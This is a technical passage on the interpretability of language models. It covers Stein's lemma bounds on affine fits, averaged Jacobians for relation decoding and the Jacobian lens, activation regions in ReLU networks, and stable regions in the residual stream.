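*Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013) states the lemma's conditions: Σ must be invertible, and the partial derivatives must have finite averages. The function may have kinks, as ReLU does, but not jumps. For example, a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has zero slope everywhere else, so its average slope is zero, but its least-squares line slopes upward.

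### From similar slopes to a good fit

For Gaussian inputs and functions without jumps, the spread of the Jacobians limits the error of the best affine fit:

mean ‖f(x) − Wx − b‖² ≤ ½ · mean ‖(J(x) − mean J) Σ^(1/2)‖²

The factor Σ^(1/2) weights each input direction by how much the inputs vary along it, so slopes in directions where the inputs don't vary contribute nothing. If the Jacobian is the same everywhere, the right-hand side is zero and the fit is perfect.

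The proof is easiest to follow for one input with variance 1. Any function of that input with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are a constant, a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic and so on, chosen to be uncorrelated under the Gaussian and scaled here to have a mean square of 1. Let cₖ be the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k. Each term above degree 0 adds cₖ² to the function's variance and k·cₖ² to its mean squared slope, because polynomials of higher degree are steeper. Fitting a line removes the terms of degree 0 and 1. By Stein's lemma, subtracting the mean slope removes the same straight-line term from the slopes. Every remaining term has a degree of at least 2, so it adds at least twice as much to the variance of the slope as to the error. For f(x) = x², only the quadratic term remains, so the bound is exact, with an error of 2 and a slope variance of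 4.

One can restate the bound with the shared fraction s, the part of the Jacobians' squared norm that their average accounts for. If s includes the same weighting by Σ^(1/2), then

R² ≥ 2s / (1 + s)

A shared fraction of 0.5 guarantees an R² of at least 0.67, and a shared fraction of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.95. A wide ReLU network with random weights has a shared fraction of about 0.5 on Gaussian inputs, and its R² is 0.73, slightly above the bound of 0.67. For a transformer block, both quantities should be computed on the update the block adds to its input, because including the copied input raises both.

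### A good fit with very different slopes

A small bound guarantees a small error, but a large bound does not imply a large error. The slope of the earlier example, x + 0.01 sin(100x), runs from 0 to 2. If x is Gaussian with variance 1, the mean slope and the least-squares slope are both 1 to any practical precision. The sine term has a variance of only 0.00005, so the line explains 99.995 per cent of the variance. But the variance of the slope is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25, about 5,000 times the actual error.

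Shortening the ripples makes the mismatch worse. The slope of x + 0.01 sin(1000x) ranges from −9 to 11, and its shared fraction is only 0.02, yet the line fits exactly as well as before. Inferring that a layer's Jacobians are similar from a high linearity score also requires a limit on how quickly the slopes change, which the fit doesn't provide.

### Inputs that aren't Gaussian

Stein's lemma depends on the shape of the Gaussian density. Its "score", the gradient of the log density, is a linear function of the input. For any other distribution with a smooth density, the score has an extra part r(x), and Yan and colleagues show that the gap between the two matrices is

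W − mean J = mean of (f(x) − mean f) r(x)ᵀ

A linear function of x contributes nothing to this average, so any gap comes from what the linear fit leaves unexplained. The two matrices are equal for an affine map, whatever the distribution, but can differ greatly for a nonlinear map, especially if the density has sharp peaks or other features that make r(x) large.

The bound on the fit's error can also fail. Suppose the inputs lie in three narrow, equally large clusters around −1, 0 and 1, and a smooth function has the constant values 0, 1 and 0 on them. The slope is zero at every input, so the Jacobians all agree, but the best line explains none of the variance. The function changes only in the gaps between clusters, where there are no inputs to measure its slope at. Gaussian inputs leave no such gaps, but residual-stream vectors may well, because massive activations place a few tokens far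 from all the others.

Attention breaks the equality even when every vector is Gaussian. When researchers fit a matrix across many tokens, each token's context varies along with its vector, whereas the Jacobian holds the context fixed. Suppose a block adds a copy of the previous token's vector, and neighbouring vectors have a correlation of 0.5 in every coordinate. The update doesn't depend on the token's own vector, so its Jacobian with respect to that vector is zero. But the least-squares matrix is half the identity, because a token's vector helps predict its neighbour's. Stein's lemma would apply to a regression on both vectors, but not to one that leaves out the previous token's vector.

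This complicates Yan and colleagues' account of averaged Jacobians as approximate least-squares maps, since they treat the model's later output as a function of one token's vector. They estimated two errors in Qwen3-8B, one from nonlinearity and one from non-Gaussian inputs, and report that both shrink as the starting layer approaches the output. However, their total adds a squared distance between vectors to a squared distance between matrices without weighting the matrices by Σ^(1/2), so rescaling the input vectors would change the total even if the predictions stayed the same. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the least-squares explanation because transformer activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers.

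### One affine map for each relation

An averaged Jacobian can be useful even if it isn't the best linear fit. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used such averages to study how a model gets from a subject, such as a country, to a related object, such as its capital. They described the relevant computation as a function F from the subject's vector at a middle layer to the vector from which the model predicts the next word. Their method has four steps:

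1. Take eight examples of the relation. For each one, write a prompt that asks for the object and lists the other seven as solved examples.
2. Compute the Jacobian Wᵢ of F at the subject's vector sᵢ, and the constant bᵢ = F(sᵢ) − Wᵢsᵢ.
3. Average the eight matrices and the eight constants to get W and b.
4. For a new subject s, compute βWs + b, where β is a fixed number, and check whether it gives the same next token as the full model.

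They tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social biases, mainly in the model GPT-J. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did poorly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. The tests included only facts that the model itself got right, about half of the 11,089 in the dataset.

The averaged Jacobian did better than a matrix fitted by linear regression to the same number of examples. This is understandable because eight input-output pairs determine the slopes along at most seven directions, while each Jacobian contains the slopes in every direction. Copying the subject's vector or adding a constant to it also did worse than the averaged Jacobian.

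The factor β is a sign that the Jacobians aren't uniform. Hernandez and colleagues made β greater than 1 because they found that W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. If F had the same Jacobian at every point between two subjects, W would predict the change correctly without β. They suggest that W predicts the direction of a change better than its size because normalisation discards changes in length.

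Each relation also has its own matrix, as expected, because "the capital of France is" and "the currency of France is" require attention to select different information from the same vector. The method therefore tests whether Jacobians agree across subjects within one kind of prompt. The need for different matrices shows that they don't agree across all prompts.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the method's success comes from what the subject's vector already contains. The study applied the method to OLMo-3-7B, where agreement with the model ranged from 87.5 per cent for capital cities to 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. It then averaged Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using other subjects of the same type, and recorded how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer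 to each relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of the relation's own map, although the neutral prompt mentions none of the relations.

If a country's vector already represents its capital prominently, the remaining layers only have to read it out, and an affine map can do that. The lookup may have happened in earlier layers. Hernandez and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their maps worked much worse when they started from the subject's initial embedding.

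The agreement rate can also overstate how much the map captures, because it depends only on the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university people had attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always produced that token would agree with the model 59 per cent of the time. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β using the same subjects on which they reported the scores, which biases those scores somewhat upward.

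Failure of the averaged Jacobian is also hard to interpret, because the relation may still have a different affine map. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training such maps instead of calculating them from derivatives.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues extended the averaging from single relations to text in general. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a vector in the middle of a model will lead it to output. For a given layer, they computed how a change in one token's vector affects the final vectors of that token and later ones, and averaged these Jacobians over prompts and positions. The lens multiplies a vector by the average Jacobian and passes the result through the model's output layer. Unlike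 the tuned lens, it is not trained to match the model's predictions, and unlike the relation maps, it has no constant term.

The averaged Jacobian J also gives a direction for each token. If the output layer uses the vector u to score a token, Jᵀu is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases that score, according to J. Researchers can add this direction to a vector at that layer to promote the token, remove it to suppress the token, or swap the directions of two tokens.

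Gurnee and colleagues carried out such tests on Claude models. Wang and Reid (2026) report in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that, in these tests, the lens gave interpretable words in a continuous band of middle layers, and edits in that band changed the model's behaviour. According to Ostrow and colleagues, when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on one subject while solving a problem about another, the lens displayed the first subject. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in cognitive science in which the brain makes a limited set of contents available to many processes at once.

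Gurnee and colleagues approximated each vector as a combination of a few of the word directions that the lens finds, with positive weights. These combinations never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance. The lens can therefore be useful even if it gives no information about how the model processes the rest.

Wang and Reid repeated the tests on the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages to compute the averages. One prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". It didn't include the word "Italy", but the averaged Jacobian carried a recognisable trace of it across 39 layers. The lens shares some limits with earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that it mostly identifies concepts that correspond to single tokens and works well only in some layers.

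### When the average misleads

An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of them, and opposite Jacobians cancel. Two matrices can illustrate a less obvious example from Ostrow and colleagues. The first matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and the second matrix does the reverse. Their average stretches both directions by 2, so it has no preferred direction, although each matrix has one.

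They found similar discrepancies in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In plots of the leading singular values and directions, the average is separate from the individual Jacobians. Some separation is inevitable, because averaging removes much of the variation that distinguishes one Jacobian from another. The plots show that the average isn't a typical Jacobian, but it could still contain a component that most of them share.

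The average Jacobian retains less of the individual Jacobians when it spans more layers. Wang and Reid measured its Frobenius norm divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors, so that the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro-2.6B, the average Jacobian of a single block scored 1.24, while the Jacobians for individual prompts scored about 1.3 to 1.5. Squaring the ratio of these scores would put the fraction shared across prompts between about 0.7 and 0.9, although much of this agreement comes from the skip connection. Over spans longer than 48 layers, the average scored only 0.13 to 0.3. Wang and Reid explain that the response to a change comes to depend on the prompt over such spans, so the Jacobians cancel when averaged.

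Cancellation can't be the whole explanation in Qwen3.6-27B, where the average scored 0.46 over 39 layers. If the skip connections copy the earlier vector to the later layer in full, they contribute an identity matrix to every Jacobian, so the average would still score 1 even if everything else cancelled. A score of 0.46 means that the later layers remove part of the copied vector consistently enough for the effect to survive averaging. This would fit Patrawala and colleagues' finding that some layers reverse changes made by the layer before.

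Averaged Jacobians can carry a whole vector more accurately and still lose the trace of a particular concept. Ouro applies the same 48 layers four times, and its training makes the vectors at the end of each loop directly readable as words. When Wang and Reid used averaged Jacobians to carry the trace of "Italy" from one loop to the next, it almost disappeared, even though they had verified that the model represented Italy in both. The carried vector's cosine with the true vector was still 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.19 for the Qwen vector that did carry the trace. Wang and Reid propose that each loop turns its conclusions into words and the next loop encodes them again nonlinearly, which no single matrix can reproduce.

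Two averages can also agree almost perfectly when the individual Jacobians vary widely. Huginn-0125, another model that Wang and Reid tested, applies a block of four layers 16 times. Average Jacobians from different repetitions had a cosine of 0.9991 when they covered the same number of steps. The high cosine reflects the weights that the repetitions share and doesn't measure how much the response varies from prompt to prompt. Despite this agreement, the lens could carry information across only about two repetitions.

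### A common component with variation around it

Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions survive averaging by splitting the length of the average response into three factors. For a change v of length 1,

‖(mean J) v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the response in individual cases. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A topic that affects many later words in the same way scores high on ρ_τ, while information about the next word's type, which soon changes, scores low.

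The lens ranks directions by the product of response size and agreement across contexts, so a direction can rank high without strong agreement. Suppose two directions have consistent effects on later positions. The first has a response of size 20 and an agreement of 0.1, while the second has a response of size 1 and perfect agreement. The first ranks higher because its product is 2 and the second's is 1, but its average response would still be a poor prediction of its response in any one context.

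They tested the theory on small transformers trained to follow several hidden states in a sequence. In one experiment, an extra signal sometimes reversed the meaning of the model's observations. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order, with those whose meaning reversed most often at the bottom. But when reversals happened half the time, the transformers' responses agreed across contexts much more than the theory predicted. This may be because the model first corrects for the reversal and then processes the result the same way in every context.

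An average of Jacobians can estimate their common component precisely even when that component is a small part of each Jacobian. Suppose each Jacobian is the sum of a fixed matrix A and an unrelated matrix with three times A's norm. The average over 1,000 prompts would differ from A by about 10 per cent, yet A would account for a tenth of the Jacobians' squared norm. Wang and Reid computed each of their averages from the same 1,000 prompts and monitored how much it shifted as they added prompts. For Huginn, the final shift was at most 1.6 per cent. This confirms that the averages are stable but doesn't show whether the individual Jacobians are alike.

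Large Jacobians also influence the average more than small ones. Yan and colleagues found that a few pairs of positions accounted for most of the squared norm in Qwen3-8B. These pairs usually linked a token to itself or a near neighbour, or involved a few especially influential positions. When they kept only the top 20 per cent of pairs, the average number of layers and positions at which an intermediate concept from their test problems appeared among the lens's top ten words rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the top 1 per cent, the average fell to 16.5. The improvement at 20 per cent suggests that the full average includes Jacobians that obscure the useful ones.

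The component that remains is similar across models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the lens's word directions in 23 language models. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions achieved 92 per cent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. In late layers, the arrangement of words agreed between model families at 0.78, on a scale from 0 for unrelated geometries to 1 for identical ones. The output layers alone gave 0.64, so much of this agreement doesn't depend on the Jacobians.

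Steering can succeed even if the Jacobians differ greatly between inputs. To promote a word, a change v has to raise that word's score, so the response Jv needs a positive component along one output direction in most contexts. The response can vary freely in the thousands of other directions. One could test whether the average describes the whole response by making small changes at inputs left out of the average, then comparing the measured responses with the predictions of the average and of each input's own Jacobian. If the individual Jacobians predicted the responses accurately and the average did not, the layers would be locally linear, but the linear map would differ between inputs, even if the lens could steer every word.

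## Detecting computation that differs by region

A layer's Jacobian may vary between inputs in an orderly way. The layer might apply one map to computer code and another to prose, or treat the first token of a text differently from later ones. Averaging over all inputs would hide such a pattern, even though a short list of maps, with a rule for choosing among them, could describe the layer well. A list of maps can describe a ReLU network exactly, but that list is far too long to be useful.

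### One affine map for each on-off pattern

A ReLU network is affine as long as none of its neurons switches on or off, so each on-off pattern determines one affine map. Each neuron in the first layer switches at a flat boundary in the input space. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish two kinds of region that other papers often conflate. An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same ReLUs are on. It is always convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the network's slope is constant, and it can contain many activation regions. For example, where a whole layer outputs zero, switching ReLUs in earlier layers on or off doesn't affect the output, so neighboring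 activation regions that differ only in those ReLUs are part of the same linear region.

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, and special choices of weights produce exponentially many regions. In a companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that random weights typically produce far fewer. The average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to N. When they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, the number along a line stayed close to N throughout training, and the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

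These numbers are small compared with the theoretical maximum, but they are still large. On a two-dimensional slice, Hanin and Rolnick found about N²/2 regions, and their bound for the whole space grows as N to the power of the input dimension. A ReLU network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 11,008 neurons, the size of the feed-forward networks in OLMo-7B, has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ regions by the standard formula for hyperplanes in general position. Almost every token would have a region to itself, so it isn't useful to test whether two tokens share one.

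### Neighbouring maps can be almost equal

Crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off. With one hidden layer, this adds a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian or removes one from it. The matrix is the product of the neuron's output weights and its input weights. If thousands of other neurons have weights of similar size, the Jacobian hardly changes. In a wide network with random weights and no biases, switching a share f of the neurons lowers the cosine between the Jacobians to about 1 − f. If two inputs differ in 500 of 10,000 neurons, their Jacobians still have a cosine of about 0.95. In a trained network, however, switching one neuron with very large weights could change the Jacobian more than switching all 500.

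In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of nearby regions as units for interpreting a network. They write each on-off pattern as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a spline code, and count the positions where two codes differ. They expect regions with similar codes to apply similar maps, provided no neuron has unusually large weights.

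When they clustered tokens in GPT-2 Small by these codes alone, many clusters had a recognisable meaning. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later one grouped terms for patients in medical trials. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they measured boundary density, which is the number of neurons that differed between two images divided by the distance between the images' vectors. It was lower for two images of the same class than for two of different classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network.

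Neither experiment measured how much the maps differ. Black and colleagues suggest measuring this with the Frobenius norm of the difference between two regions' matrices, but their results are counts of neurons, not weighted by each neuron's effect on the output. They also found directions in GPT-2 Small that kept much the same meaning across many regions, and inferred that the layer's maps are similar to some extent. However, they compared token vectors with those directions and didn't test what the layer did to them.

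### Boundaries near the data

Region boundaries can gather in particular parts of the input space. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) counted the regions in four equally large squares of a trained classifier's input space. The two squares near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while the two further away contained 32,018 and 33,273. Late in training, region boundaries had moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary, which they call region migration.

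Researchers follow this process in larger networks using a measure called local complexity. They place a small frame of points around an input, pass the points through the network, and count the neurons whose inputs are positive at some points and negative at others.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects region migration to massive activations. If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, it can determine the sign of most neurons' inputs, so a small change in the other coordinates switches few neurons. In Pythia models, local complexity fell during training as massive activations grew. In Pythia-160m, zeroing the six largest activations raised local complexity from 2,483 to 3,256, while zeroing six random ones raised it only to 2,518.

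Zeroing the largest activations also cut the model's accuracy from 41 to 21 per cent, so the rise in complexity may partly reflect the unfamiliar vectors that later layers received. The paper's theory covers ReLU networks with skip connections but omits attention and normalisation. Normalisation could produce the same result more simply. A massive activation lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks the frame around it, and a smaller frame crosses fewer boundaries.

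Low local complexity is evidence that a Jacobian stays accurate for small changes around an input, but it doesn't show that two distant inputs have the same Jacobian.

### Smooth gates and attention

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, interpret ReLU as assigning each input to one region, and functions such as the sigmoid and softmax as dividing each input among several. In a transformer, the border between regions is therefore a band where one map gradually changes into another. For example, the smooth function in Llama's gates, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has a slope of −0.03 at z = −5, 0.5 at z = 0 and 1.03 at z = 5.

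In models that use SwiGLU, such as Llama and Qwen, inputs with the same pattern of gate signs don't necessarily have similar Jacobians. The network multiplies each gate by another weighted sum of the inputs. When a gate is fully on, its value is roughly z, so the product is quadratic and its slope keeps changing even far from the point where the gate switches.

Attention also divides its inputs into regions. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and a larger dot product gives that token more weight. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) starts from a simplified version in which the token with the largest dot product gets all the weight. If the keys are fixed, each token gets all the weight for a convex set of queries, and the output is constant throughout that set.

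Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring token on each side of a border still gets the most weight. If there are 1,000 tokens and the highest score is at least 10 above any other, the remaining tokens together get at most about 4 per cent of the weight, and the output is nearly constant. If the lead is only 5, they could get up to 87 per cent. Jaca and colleagues found that attention weights were usually spread out, so many queries probably lie too close to a border for this approximation to hold. Su and Liu also leave out the effects of normalisation.

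The maximum number of regions in their simplified transformer grows exponentially with depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) derives exponential growth for a different construction. Both results describe what some choice of weights can achieve, but a trained model may have far fewer regions, as trained ReLU networks do.

### Two computations behind a linearity score of 0.993

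A layer with just two regions can pass most of the usual tests for linearity. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the layer compute

y = (x₁, x₂ + 0.2|x₁|)

The update is (0, 0.2|x₁|). The variance of |x₁| is 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363, so the update's variance is 0.04 × 0.363 = 0.0145, and the output's total variance is 2.0145. Because |x₁| is the same for x₁ and −x₁, it is uncorrelated with x₁, and it is independent of x₂. No matrix can therefore predict any of the update's variance, and the update R² is 0. Yet the linearity score is 1 − 0.0145/2.0145 = 0.993.

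The Jacobian depends only on the sign of x₁:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian if x₁ > 0 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| Jacobian if x₁ < 0 | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 1) |

The products of matching entries sum to 1 + 1 − 0.04 = 1.96, and each matrix has a squared norm of 2.04, so the cosine is 1.96/2.04 = 0.961. Subtracting the identity leaves one non-zero entry in each matrix, 0.2 in one and −0.2 in the other, so the cosine between the update Jacobians is −1.

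The update is exactly 0.2x₁ in one half and −0.2x₁ in the other, so fitting the halves separately raises R² from 0 to 1 in both. The layer is linear within each region, but the two computations cancel in a single fit and in the average update Jacobian. A score that compares only output directions would also miss the difference, because both computations write to the second coordinate.

### A test for regional computation

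In the example, the border is known in advance. In a transformer, one has to guess which inputs a layer might treat differently and then check the guess. The following test doesn't come from any single paper but combines measures that researchers have published separately:

1. Choose groups of inputs before looking at their Jacobians, such as tokens from code and tokens from prose. Take one token per text, so that tokens from the same text don't make a group look uniform. Compute each block Jacobian with the token's original context in place, and subtract the identity.
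2. Correct for the effect of normalisation on scale by multiplying each update Jacobian by the root mean square of its input's coordinates. Record any remaining differences in norm separately.
3. Average the cosines between update Jacobians for pairs within the same group and for pairs from different groups. Random vectors can estimate these cosines without computing the full matrices.
4. Use one input's Jacobian to predict how the block's update responds to a small change at another input. Compare the error with that of the second input's own Jacobian, and with the error from predicting no response.
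5. Move in small steps along a straight line from an input in one group to an input in another, keeping the context fixed. Compute the Jacobian at each step to find where it changes.
6. Repeat the comparison in a block with random weights, and again after shuffling the inputs between groups.

Step 4 shows that two Jacobians must be very similar for one to replace the other. If two update Jacobians have equal norms and a cosine of c, using one to predict the other's response to random directions gives a mean squared error of 2(1 − c), relative to the mean squared response. Predicting no response gives a relative error of 1, so the substitute Jacobian does better only if c is above 0.5. Even at c = 0.8, the typical error is 63 per cent of the response. In the two-variable example, a Jacobian from the wrong side gives an error of 200 per cent.

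The path in step 5 lets you check whether the sampled points are close enough together. The total change in the update between two inputs equals the average update Jacobian along the line, multiplied by the difference between the inputs. If the sampled Jacobians don't reproduce that change, the steps are too far apart and may have missed a narrow band where the slope is steep. A sudden fall in the cosine suggests a border, while a steady decline suggests that the map changes continuously.

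The cosines from step 3 allow three main outcomes:

| Similarity within groups | Similarity between groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The layer responds in much the same way to all the sampled inputs |
| High | Low | The layer computes differently for the two groups |
| Low | Low | The groups don't match the layer's regions, or the map changes from input to input |

Even if both similarities are high, the layer could add a different constant to each group. One can check for this by subtracting the shared linear part from each update and comparing each group's average of what remains.

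If both similarities are low, other groups may work better, such as the clusters in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). The paper fits 12 statistical models that divide residual stream vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B into clusters, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. Gemma's clusters mostly follow particular tokens, whereas Llama's follow broader themes. The clusters are based on where the vectors lie, so a layer may apply the same map to several clusters or different maps within one.

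The two controls in step 6 guard against different mistakes. Shuffling shows how large a gap between the two similarities could arise by chance, but it can't rule out a gap caused only by the distance between vectors. Vectors from the same group usually lie closer together, and almost any smooth function has more similar slopes at nearby inputs. Even in a random ReLU network, Jacobians become less alike as the angle between inputs grows. Passing the trained model's vectors through a random block reveals this effect. Another check is to compare within-group pairs with between-group pairs that are the same distance apart.

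Context can produce or hide a difference between Jacobians. Code and prose lead to different attention patterns, so a block might respond differently even if the token's vector is the same. To separate the effect of context from that of the vector, one can place the same vector in both contexts and compare the Jacobians. The one-token texts that Fernando and Guitchounts used can't separate these effects because they have no surrounding context.

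A small sample can miss a rare region. If one token in a thousand triggers a different computation, a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a few tokens with very large linear errors, and it would be sensible to add these to the sample.

Published results cover parts of this procedure. Skifstad and colleagues compared prompts of the same and different types, and Farnik and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones. Neither team measured the cosine between update Jacobians.

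### Stable regions in the residual stream

The most direct evidence of regions in language models comes from moving along paths, as in step 5, but measuring the final output instead of a layer's Jacobian. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They ran the model on prompt A, replaced its vector with each of 50 mixtures of the two in turn, and recorded how far the final vector moved.

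Along the path between two prompts with different meanings, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then levelled off. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". Between similar prompts, such as two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed steadily.

A wider test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost steadily. Two-dimensional slices through the residual stream showed patches of nearly constant output, some of which appeared to split during training. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

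These stable regions are much larger than the regions of piecewise-linear theory. Moving from one prompt to another typically crossed one visible border, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. Individually, most of those sign changes evidently had little effect on the output.

A stable region is one where the output is nearly constant, which is a stricter condition than a nearly constant Jacobian. A function with a slope of 5 throughout a region is linear there but not stable. Conversely, all the slopes in a flat stretch are small, so they can differ greatly in direction while the output barely changes. The experiment therefore shows that the model's response varies strongly along some paths, but not that the model applies a distinct linear map in each stable region.

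The jumps also don't show which layer is responsible, because the experiment runs all the remaining layers together. If each of the 23 later blocks in Qwen2-0.5B made the middle of a path only 10 per cent steeper relative to the whole, the middle would end up about nine times as steep. So the whole model could have a sharp border even if every block were fairly close to linear. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the vector after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump was smoother but still clear, which would fit a gradual build-up.

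Two details of the method complicate the comparison between similar and different prompts. The plots divide each distance by the distance at the end of the path, so a straight line could mean the output changed a lot or hardly at all. Janiak and colleagues take steady movement as a sign that two similar prompts share a region, but untrained models, which have no stable regions, also produce nearly straight lines. In addition, the earlier tokens always come from prompt A, so for unrelated passages the path ends at B's vector in A's context, a combination the model may never encounter in normal use.

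The last token seems to matter a great deal. The pairs of book passages with the gentlest paths consistently ended in the same token, while those with the steepest paths ended in different ones. Right after the first layer, a vector still holds mostly information about its own token, so some of the borders may separate words rather than broader meanings.

### Maps fitted token by token

Another approach is to fit a separate matrix around each input. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, did this for individual layers of DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, which have no attention. For each token, Yoo fitted a linear map from layer inputs to outputs using the 64 tokens with the most similar vectors, then used the map to predict the layer's output for the original token. Because the map changes with the input, it can in principle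 follow a layer that computes differently in different regions.

Yoo substituted each prediction for the true output and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Larger prediction errors generally caused larger changes. The rank correlation between error size and change was 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, 0.61 to 0.87 in the Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the part of the update the local maps miss is especially important for the model's behaviour. But larger errors would usually change the output more even if they pointed in random directions. Adding random errors of the same size would show whether the missed part affects the output more than its size alone would explain.

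Yoo also compared the linear maps with small neural networks, grouping the results by the size of the error. The output change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same:

| Error level | Error, linear map | Error, small network | Output change, linear map | Output change, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
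| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |

Where errors were low, the linear maps did better by both measures. Where errors were high, the small networks had only slightly smaller errors than the linear maps but changed the output a third as much. One explanation is that some neighbourhoods contain more than one computation, which a single linear map can't represent. Another is that the networks' errors happened to point in directions that have little effect on later layers.

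The errors are surprisingly large for maps that adapt to each input. Across all levels, the linear maps had an average relative error of 0.41, or about 17 per cent of the output's squared length. By comparison, a single matrix with a linearity score of 0.99 leaves only 1 per cent of the variance unexplained. The two measures aren't identical, because the linearity score uses centred data, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

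The local maps may fail because the neighbourhoods are so small. The vectors in these models have at least 512 coordinates, but 64 neighbours span at most 64 dimensions. The standard least-squares solution sends everything outside that span to zero, including parts of the vector that the skip connection simply copies. A local map can therefore fail even on a layer that copies its input perfectly. Predicting the layer's update (its output minus its input) instead of its full output would avoid this error, because the copied part would no longer need fitting.

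For the same reason, differences between the fitted maps wouldn't be evidence of regions. Two tokens with different neighbours get matrices that act on different sets of directions, even if the layer applies one affine map to both. Using more neighbours than coordinates would solve this problem, but with about 17,000 sampled tokens per layer, many of the added neighbours would be far away and might belong to other regions. The exact Jacobian avoids this trade-off because computing it requires no neighbours.
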